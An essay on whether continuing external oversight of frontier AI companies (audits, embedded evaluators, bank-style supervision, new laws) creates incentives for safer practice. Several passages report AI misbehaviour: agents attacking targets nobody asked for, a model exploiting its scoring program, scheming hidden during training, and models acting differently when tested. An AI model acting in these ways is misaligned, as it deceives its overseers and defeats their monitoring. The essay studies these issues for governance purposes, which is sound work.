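# Whether ongoing external oversight of AI companies creates incentives for industry-wide safety improvements

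## What ongoing external oversight of AI companies means

Ongoing external oversight of an AI company is continuing scrutiny by people who do not work for it, rather than a single test before a launch or a yearly visit. These people may come from a non-profit, a consulting firm or a government agency, and they may examine the company's models, its security, or how its managers decide that a model is safe enough to use. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI companies, the small group of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

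Some supporters of oversight argue that, besides catching mistakes, it will make the company under observation take more care, and that its rivals will then have to do the same. How plausible this is depends a good deal on the kind of oversight, because the term covers everything from a three-week test over an internet connection to a state official who can stop a launch.

### Why the question arises

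A frontier AI company pays the salaries and computing bills for all of its own safety work, and it loses weeks to that work while a competitor releases its product. But if the work prevents an accident, much of the benefit goes to customers, strangers and competitors, who would have suffered part of the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as an example of how one failure can set back a whole industry, including its safer firms. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore spend less on safety than everyone affected would want, even if its managers are honest about the risks.

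Brundage and colleagues write that the conflict can appear inside a company as pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a release date. Competition makes the conflict worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom".

Customers and governments might correct for this if they could tell a careful company from a careless one, but mostly they can't. The companies test their own models and publish reports on the results, which readers have to take on trust. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules". Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits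 in an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites the tobacco industry, whose companies hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, as a case where such trust went badly wrong.

If a careless firm can make the same safety claims as a careful one, the careful firm pays more for safety and earns nothing in return. Economists call this adverse selection, and over time it drives careful firms out of the market or leads them to take less care.

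AI companies have fair reasons not to publish everything. Some of the relevant information would help attackers, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting outside experts see the confidential material and report their conclusions publicly.

### Who watches, how often, what, and with what power

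Anderljung and colleagues used "external scrutiny" for any study of an AI system by people the developer does not employ. Brundage and colleagues later distinguished *verification*, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used, from *evaluation*, which means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it. An *audit* is a systematic check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. In AI, that standard is not settled. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that the field still had no agreed account of what a rigorous audit involves.

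Several kinds of organisation oversee AI companies from outside. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in testing frontier models; METR and Transluce are non-profits. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a commercial evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are state bodies that test models before release. Thomas (2026) proposed a hybrid for the United States, in which a self-regulatory organisation for AI would operate under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Google and the head of Google DeepMind have since backed versions of the idea.

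External evaluators also differ in how long they stay. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a longer assessment, in which METR spent a month studying the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. This lets them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its use and talk directly to staff. However, "embedded" refers only to where evaluators work, so an embedded team may still leave after a few weeks.

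Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of checks by how quickly the thing being checked changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run or a serious incident should trigger its own review. A deployed product's behaviour can change within days, so they want it monitored automatically. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts they are based on change.

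The main difference in what outsiders examine is whether they look only at the model's behaviour or also at everything around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the wider scope, citing the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The problem arose well before there was a final model, so testing the final model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its models run.

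Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with far broader permissions. Or the public interface may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly guarded server. A thief who stole them could run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the company's models and software, computing hardware, and decision-making together.

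Finally, oversight varies in what outsiders can do with their findings. Some can only advise the company, some can also publish, and a few, in other industries, can give orders. In banking, this last kind of oversight is called *supervision*, which Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines as a public authority's combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, examine new products before they reach the market and require changes. An AI supervisor with similar powers could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

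Overseers can have access to an AI company without having power over it. An embedded evaluator, for example, may learn more about a model than any civil servant but be unable to stop its release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such an arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### The AI Assurance Levels

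The most detailed attempt to grade audits is the scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. At each higher level, auditors check more for themselves instead of taking the company's word, and they get more access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal workings. Gray-box access lies in between.

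| Level | Duration | What the company opens up | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, including its written-out reasoning, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements about training; some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; secret systems; any deliberate concealment |
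| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents; staff in safety, security, policy and product | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full computing records; internal messages about safety; any system, process or decision the auditors choose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
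| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware for physical testing; buildings and staff at short notice, to several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but it goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. They also examine the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Interviews matter as much as documents at this level. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, told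 Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. The first two levels can expose error and sloppiness in a company that is basically honest. AAL-3 is meant for a company that may be hiding something, so auditors need unrestricted access. Even then, someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for that degree of distrust, in uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

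Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 was feasible by about mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they call both dates uncertain. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the highest level several million dollars a year. If those figures are roughly right, money is not the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation.

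The scale grades how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, but it does not specify what happens after the audit. A company could submit to an AAL-3 audit and then ignore the result, so a high grade alone may not give it an incentive to improve safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that auditing needs standards that companies have strong reasons to meet.

At the end of 2025, most practice fell below the first level. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was, by the same paper's count, among the first AAL-1 audits. In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's access at Anthropic, which the company calls employee-like, seems closest to AAL-2. The four pilots announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* look more limited,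 and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six on site for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay with access to a handful of models and selected documents. Judging by duration and access, these two pilots probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. They are well short of AAL-3, since OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see anything more.

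### Informing a company and motivating it

Oversight can improve safety in two ways, which its advocates often conflate. It can reveal faults that a company did not know about, and it can give the company a reason to deal with faults that it already knows about or could find if it looked.

The work of the British and American government institutes is an example of informing. They tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The developers didn't need to fear anyone to act on these findings, much as a software firm fixes flaws found by people it hires to break into its systems. One of OpenAI's four pilots is almost entirely a case of informing. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a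 lot like contract work.

Suppose a company's engineers know that their monitoring misses some of the AI agents at work inside the firm, but they leave the gap open because closing it would take people off a product due next month. An outside evaluator who can publish the finding, or pass it to an authority that can delay the product, gives the company a stronger reason to close the gap, even though the engineers already knew about it. The company may even close it before the evaluator arrives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the expectation of independent review "may encourage" companies to invest in stronger safeguards earlier, but they cite no instance of this.

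The claim that oversight creates incentives is mainly about this second effect, and it needs different evidence. If outsiders find many faults and a company repairs them, that shows the outsiders were competent and the company was willing to listen. It doesn't show that the company took more care anywhere the outsiders hadn't looked. Showing that requires comparing how companies behave with and without the prospect of inspection. The two effects also depend on different conditions. A private report to the right engineer can be enough to inform a company, but a company that would rather not act has to expect some consequence if it doesn't.

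The distinction between informing a company and changing its incentives is unclear in one case. Anderljung and colleagues note that developers may have reasons to "put blinders on" and stay unaware of serious problems. A bad test result creates an awkward record and perhaps an obligation to delay, so the easiest course is not to run the test. An outsider who runs it anyway gives the company information it had chosen not to have. If the company runs the test itself because it expects an outsider to do so, oversight has changed its incentives, even though no one knew of the fault until then.

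## The argument that being watched makes companies safer

People who expect oversight to change a company's behaviour usually start with the problems of letting the company check itself. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure to sign off early. A company may also prefer not to look very hard for faults, and extra expertise won't change that.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) illustrates that reluctance with the example of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers already study how a model changes during training, but mostly to fix problems that make it less capable or harder to use. A model that schemed without showing it could still be a good product, so engineers would have no commercial reason to look for scheming. Apollo has the impression that the teams responsible are already rushed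 and short of resources. It also expects them to face pressure to conclude, when something goes wrong, that the cause was easy to find and fix.

Apollo plans to conduct outside assessments of training, so it stands to gain if people accept this argument. Still, the argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A team with a launch date and a long list of bugs will tend to leave the invisible problems until last, however much its members care about safety.

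In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of the case, which relied mostly on pressure from outside the company. They described AI governance as partly an information problem. If outside experts supplied more information about the models, users could choose among them more carefully and press developers to act responsibly, and campaigners and legislators could do their work better. Anderljung and colleagues thought reliable information was close to necessary for good governance but "far from sufficient". Later writers have kept this idea and added ways the presence of outsiders might affect decisions inside the company.

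### How watching might change decisions

The most obvious way that being watched could make a company safer is that outsiders may catch it cutting corners. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable, but readers can't easily tell whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that an independent party check, and gives better compliance as one of the main benefits. It lists the cost, the security risk and possible damage to the company's reputation among the drawbacks. The possible damage to reputation is useful as a deterrent, though, because a review that could never embarrass a company would give it little reason to comply.

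In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives embedded evaluators much the same job. They would check that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. He considers this the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable. Without verification, a company that secretly broke such a promise would gain on those that kept theirs, and each would have reason to suspect the others.

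People may also decide differently if they know they will have to explain the decision. Apollo proposes *process reviews*, in which a developer records each time it intervened in a training run, what its staff had seen, and what they did about it. Suppose a model has learned to exploit a flaw in the program that scores its work. The team can fix the scoring and restart training from a point before the problem began, or it can add training examples of better behaviour in the hope of overwriting the learned behaviour.

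Either response may be reasonable on its own, but Apollo worries about the cumulative effect of many such fixes, especially when staff respond to alarming passages in a model's written-out reasoning by training it on nicer-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and the developer loses a warning sign. Companies have an incentive to play down how much of this they have done. An engineer who has to tell an outside reader what she saw and what she did about it has some reason to choose a response she can defend. However, Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how many such fixes are acceptable, so a reviewer might receive a full explanation and have no standard to judge it by.

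The reviewer also has to understand the explanation. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions and to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Accountability depends on closing that gap, because a manager can explain away almost any decision to someone who knows much less about it.

Oversight might also help safety staff win arguments inside the company. Brundage and colleagues discuss *groupthink*, the tendency of people in close-knit teams to keep their doubts to themselves and talk one another out of warnings, and they think independent auditors can counteract it. Suppose a safety engineer wants two more weeks of testing before a launch, and the head of product wants to release on Tuesday. If nobody outside the company will ever hear about the disagreement, the product head can overrule the engineer with few personal consequences.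 If an evaluator will read the test results and interview the engineer, the product head has to think about how the decision will look. The engineer can also object by saying that the evaluators will ask about the decision, which is less accusatory than calling the product head reckless.

For this to work, evaluators need to reach the right people. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff and prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards. With both, evaluators could hear an objection that a manager had buried and take it to the directors.

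Brundage and colleagues expect developers to be rewarded for verified care, which would give them a motive beyond fear of exposure. A hospital or government department buying an AI system usually can't examine the model itself, but it could rely on an audit shared by many buyers. Developers that passed would then have an advantage in competing for contracts. Manufacturers of consumer products already pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their goods, because buyers avoid goods without a trusted certificate.

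The same paper describes a legal benefit. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, so a company may make a decision in good faith that a judge finds negligent years later. A recognised audit at the time would give the company evidence that it had taken care.

Insurers could add to the reward. Some exclude harms from AI because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly measured. If audits gave them usable data, they could offer developers cover and charge less to businesses that build on audited models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has proposed a standard along these lines. Two of Brundage's co-authors work there, and others work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so the paper's optimism about demand for audits deserves some caution. That optimism is also mostly a forecast, since only a few developers were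 taking part in outside assessments, all voluntarily, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025.

### The race to the top

If customers and insurers reward one company for its care, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Amodei calls this the *race to the top*, and in September he described it as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes three ways he thinks it works: other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes other employers to match them, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He adds that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

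Amodei's most specific evidence concerns recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he reports that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen customers and the media produce a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he thinks people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

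This seems plausible to me only up to a point.

If several sought-after engineers leave a company for a rival and all cite the same practice there, the company can respond fairly easily by adopting it. But Amodei's story makes his own company look good, he names neither X nor the rivals, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects it sends a distorted signal. Anthropic wants recruits who fit its culture, so a candidate may praise X to get the job. The company the candidate turned down then hears that X decided the matter and overestimates how much recruits care about X. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Still, the distortion suggests that the pressure could fade if rivals came to discount what departing candidates tell them.

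Amodei's story about recruits doesn't include evaluators, but they could have a role in it. A candidate choosing between two companies that both claim to follow a safety practice can't see whether either of them does, so the easiest way for a rival to match the practice is to announce it. If an outsider has confirmed the practice at one company, an announcement alone from the other looks weaker, and the rival has to adopt the practice and let someone check.

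Leading by example in this way has a drawback. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". Even if a race to the top worked perfectly, it would only bring rivals up to the leader's level.

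Competition can also make companies less safe. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public stays exposed to the least careful. They want wide participation partly because a company is less tempted to cut corners for a short-term lead when its competitors face the same checks. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge, though Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's first pilots fall short of it.

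### The incentive condition

All of these mechanisms depend on a company comparing the cost of a precaution with what it might lose by skipping it. The economist Gary Becker formalised this kind of comparison in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), where he treated a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Authorities can therefore deter offences by catching more offenders or punishing them more severely.

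A simple version for AI companies needs one more term, because an evaluator who finds a problem may not report it, or the company may remove it from the published report. The company takes a costly safety measure when

$$p \times h \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that outsiders detect the missing measure, $h$ is the chance that they report it honestly if they detect it, $L$ is the company's loss if they report it, and $C$ is the cost of the measure. The loss can include anything the company wants to avoid, such as a fine, a delayed launch, a lost contract or a recruit who goes elsewhere. The left-hand side is the expected loss from skipping the measure.

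Suppose a company would lose 10 units by adopting a safety measure and 30 units if it were exposed for skipping it. The table shows what happens as the other conditions change.

| Situation | Detection | Honest reporting | Loss if reported | Expected loss | Cost of measure | Does the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little oversight | 5% | 100% | 30 | 1.5 | 10 | No |
| Close oversight | 50% | 100% | 30 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
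| Close oversight, half the findings reported | 50% | 50% | 30 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Close oversight, milder consequences | 50% | 100% | 15 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Close oversight, measure delays a launch | 50% | 100% | 30 | 15 | 18 | No |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% changes the company's decision, as supporters of oversight hope. But any one of three fairly ordinary problems changes it back. Evaluators might report only half of what they find, exposure might cost the company half as much, or a competitor's release might make delay more expensive, raising the cost of the measure to 18.

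Rearranging the condition gives the chance of detection at which the company is indifferent, $C/(hL)$. With honest reporting and the original figures, this is one in three. It rises to two in three if evaluators report only half of their findings, or to three in five if delay instead raises the cost to 18. Better detection can therefore make up for some weakness elsewhere, but not all of it. If the measure cost 40, the company would skip it even if evaluators were certain to notice and report the omission, because it would lose at most 30. This is a problem for the argument because the precautions that matter most may be expensive, such as holding back a flagship model for several months.

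In this example, the company would take any precaution that cost less than 1.5 even with little oversight. Close oversight adds the precautions that cost between 1.5 and 15. An evaluator who sees a company taking cheap precautions therefore can't infer that oversight contributed to that decision.

The condition treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a real decision may fall to a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date and who expects to have a different job by the time a critical report appears. That manager may skip a measure that would be worthwhile for the company, while a safety lead who cares about the work or a professional reputation may push for one that wouldn't be. Oversight can therefore change who wins an internal dispute without much changing the company's total expected loss.

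A safety measure may also recover some or all of its cost. If a precaution that costs 10 saves the company 4 by preventing accidents and repairs, its net cost is 6, and an expected loss of 7.5 is enough to make the company act. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to save developers money by finding faults before they become costly incidents. Apollo is more doubtful. It accepts that an outsider might save a developer a large sum by catching a faulty part of the training process a few days early. But developers already have strong reasons to look for faults that cost them money, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most useful on problems the company has less reason to investigate, where the savings are likely to be small.

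### Why supporters prefer continuous watching

A company can behave better during an inspection than it normally does. Anderljung and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. AI models may also behave differently during tests, even without any instruction from the company. Apollo Research gives *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough.

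Even a genuine surprise visit can miss a temporary lapse. Suppose a team switches off part of its monitoring for four weeks before a launch, and inspectors come unannounced for one week at a random time of year. The visit would overlap with the lapse about one time in ten. If a report would lead to a loss of 30, the expected loss is at most about 3, far below the 10 that the team might save. The inspectors could still find traces in the records afterwards, if the records are good and they know what to look for. If the company knows the date in advance, it can schedule the lapse around the visit. It can't do that with evaluators who are always there, though they may still fail to notice the lapse.

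The other advantage is that evaluators can object while a decision is still easy to change. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety problems may cost less to fix if they are found early in development. In the incentive condition, continuous oversight could therefore lower the cost of a measure as well as raise the chance of detection. Changing the training data in the second week of a run may be a modest expense. Making the same change a few days before release could mean retraining the model and missing the launch, which could raise the cost from 10 to 18.

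Apollo adds that some evidence may be temporary. A tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and then become hidden, either because the model has learned to conceal it or because later training has covered it up, so an evaluator who saw only the finished model would miss it. Apollo is very uncertain how often scheming would be easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify the effort.

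Testing a finished model also delays its release, since the testers can't begin until the model is nearly ready. Apollo expects assessments that run alongside training to avoid this delay, which would remove one of the main practical objections to outside testing. But if the evaluators discover in the second week that a run has gone wrong, someone at the company still has to agree to interrupt training and fix it.

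## The argument that oversight needs legal power

If the company refuses to interrupt the training run, an evaluator can object and perhaps publish the objection, but the run continues. Some people who accept nearly all of the case for continuous oversight think it fails here. The company knows before the evaluators arrive that it will make the final decision, so these critics want someone involved who can overrule it.

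Evaluators mainly affect the first two terms of the incentive condition, detection and honest reporting. The loss a company suffers when it is caught has to come from someone else. A public authority can add to that loss with fines, or it can remove the saving from skipping a safety measure by blocking the release. In the earlier example, a company skipped a measure costing 40 even when it was certain to be caught, because exposure would cost it at most 30. If the measure is several months of extra work before a launch, and an authority can keep the model off the market until the work is done, skipping it no longer saves the 40, because the launch has to wait anyway. The authority still needs monitoring to find out that the work is missing.

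### Examiners and evaluators

Amodei's September essay cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since bank regulators sometimes place staff inside the banks they oversee. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, disputed the comparison in a CNBC report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarised in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Government examiners at a large bank can use its internal systems and question its staff, as Amodei's evaluators would. But the examiners can also order the bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force management changes and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and report but would have none of these powers, and Hill said she didn't know what they would be doing there without them.

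Hill thinks that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly holds that an audit should expose a company to a judgement with consequences. She calls an audit that can have no consequences "audit washing".

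Albert Ziegler has done the kind of work these critics object to. He leads AI at the security company XBOW, which tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He agrees that his team has no veto, but says it can document a risk the developer missed and force the developer to make an informed decision before release. That helps if the developer wanted to know about the risk, but makes little difference if it already knew.

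In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision with companies at all. He agrees with Amodei about the commercial race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His remedy is regulation that changes what the market rewards.

Hill doesn't think power is enough by itself. Bank examiners work within a detailed legal framework, while frontier AI has no agreed rules about what is forbidden, where an evaluator may use judgement, or what should follow a serious finding. An official with power but no rules to follow could act arbitrarily, or could fail to act for fear of being arbitrary.

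### How bank supervision works

In bank supervision, having a team that follows one bank for years and can ask for nearly anything matters more than having officials inside the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, stations examiners permanently at the largest ones, while British regulators do most of the same work from their own offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Such teams read regular reports, some daily, and meet managers and directors. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its risks competently, and they go through the underlying data themselves when an answer worries them.

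Wills emphasises that supervisors can sit in on internal meetings, or ask for more data because something looks odd, without opening a formal investigation. They can also start with informal advice and keep formal enforcement for a bank that won't cooperate.

This discretion gives companies a reason to be candid. Suppose a company discovers a gap in its monitoring, and the regulator must impose a penalty of 10 for every gap it learns about. If the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding the gap costs 5 on average and reporting it costs 10, so the company hides it. Now suppose a supervisor can require only a repair costing 2 when a company reports a gap voluntarily, but can impose restrictions costing 20 when it catches a company concealing one. Hiding the gap now costs 10 on average and reporting it costs 2. Reporting is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is below 10%.

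The same discretion has drawbacks, several of which Wills lists. Companies may not know what they must do to comply, and officials may be biased, too deferential or too zealous. Supervisors also usually promise to keep what they learn confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a bank earned leniency by being open or got it through connections.

American regulators are now narrowing bank supervision. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far they could look back. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies are restraining supervisory warnings and enforcement, and want less attention to process and documentation. Bank examiners can still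 use capital and losses, but an AI supervisor has no comparable measure of how dangerous a company is and would have to rely heavily on the kind of process evidence that bank examiners are now supposed to give less weight. Hill acknowledges that bank supervision has also failed to prevent some large collapses.

### Two designs for AI

Wills would start by legally prohibiting companies from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could follow up by attending meetings or asking for more documents. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another, but they would have stronger powers to use if they found something serious.

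Wills prefers this to detailed rules because nobody yet knows what the rules should be. Supervisors could learn on the job, including about models that companies use internally and haven't announced. The small number of frontier developers helps, since giving each one its own team would be far too expensive in an industry with thousands of firms. But the government would have to recruit people who could earn much more at the companies they supervised. Wills hopes that public service and decision-making power would attract enough of them.

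Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that the American government could oversee AI companies itself any time soon. In *Send Them In* (2026), he proposes that independent organisations do so with legal power from the government. He writes that the current arrangement "is no system of governance", because developers choose whether to invite evaluators after an incident and may then give them six days.

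Under Leicht's plan, a few outsiders would always be inside each company, with access to its Slack channels and logs, and could request conversations with executives. They would also investigate incidents when the government asked. Leicht prefers independent organisations partly because they already have the expertise and the trust of safety staff. He also dislikes the idea of officials sitting inside private companies. He expects the White House and the departments to keep fighting over who controls AI policy, and an independent evaluator could work for whichever of them won.

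Leicht wants a law but doesn't expect one soon enough, so he suggests the White House tell the companies what it wants. If something went wrong, the national cyber director would call Sam Altman and ask him to let the evaluators in. Leicht thinks companies planning to sell shares, or worried about their relations with the administration, would rather comply than sue. He admits this is "not precisely constitutional" and that it replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another.

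Some evidence suggests that the government can act without a new law. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), written after a clash over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, concludes that the United States has the power and willingness to stop a frontier model from spreading. The country has no settled answer about who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it. That power gives companies a reason to avoid annoying the White House, but doing so may not require them to be careful.

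### The laws and bills

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving regulators legal power over the models themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no regular schedule for evaluations, so the Commission's role is closer to that of an investigator than a resident inspection team.

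California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. Leicht notes that California has since joined a few other states in adopting a system of independent verification organisations.

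The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with two levels of outside checking. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published framework. The auditor would get access to the necessary records, staff and systems, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The company would publish a redacted version of the report.

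A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, both for models it uses internally and for those it sells. It would report to the department and the company simultaneously, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access.

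The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be honest. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide who qualifies as an auditor, what auditors may examine and where their findings go, and the bill covers all three to some extent. Each developer would still choose and hire its own licensed verifier.

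The penalties look weaker. A developer that broke the transparency and auditing rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If it ignored its own framework for 30 days before a launch, it would owe at most $30 million for that violation, or 0.3% of the minimum AI spending that makes a developer "very large". A company in a close race might willingly pay that for a month's lead. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and the company couldn't treat an order as just another expense.

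A stronger power in the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. PolicyRisk, another such service, puts the civil penalty for violating an order at up to $10 million, with possible criminal liability. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A verifier could find many careless practices that did not pose an imminent risk on that scale.

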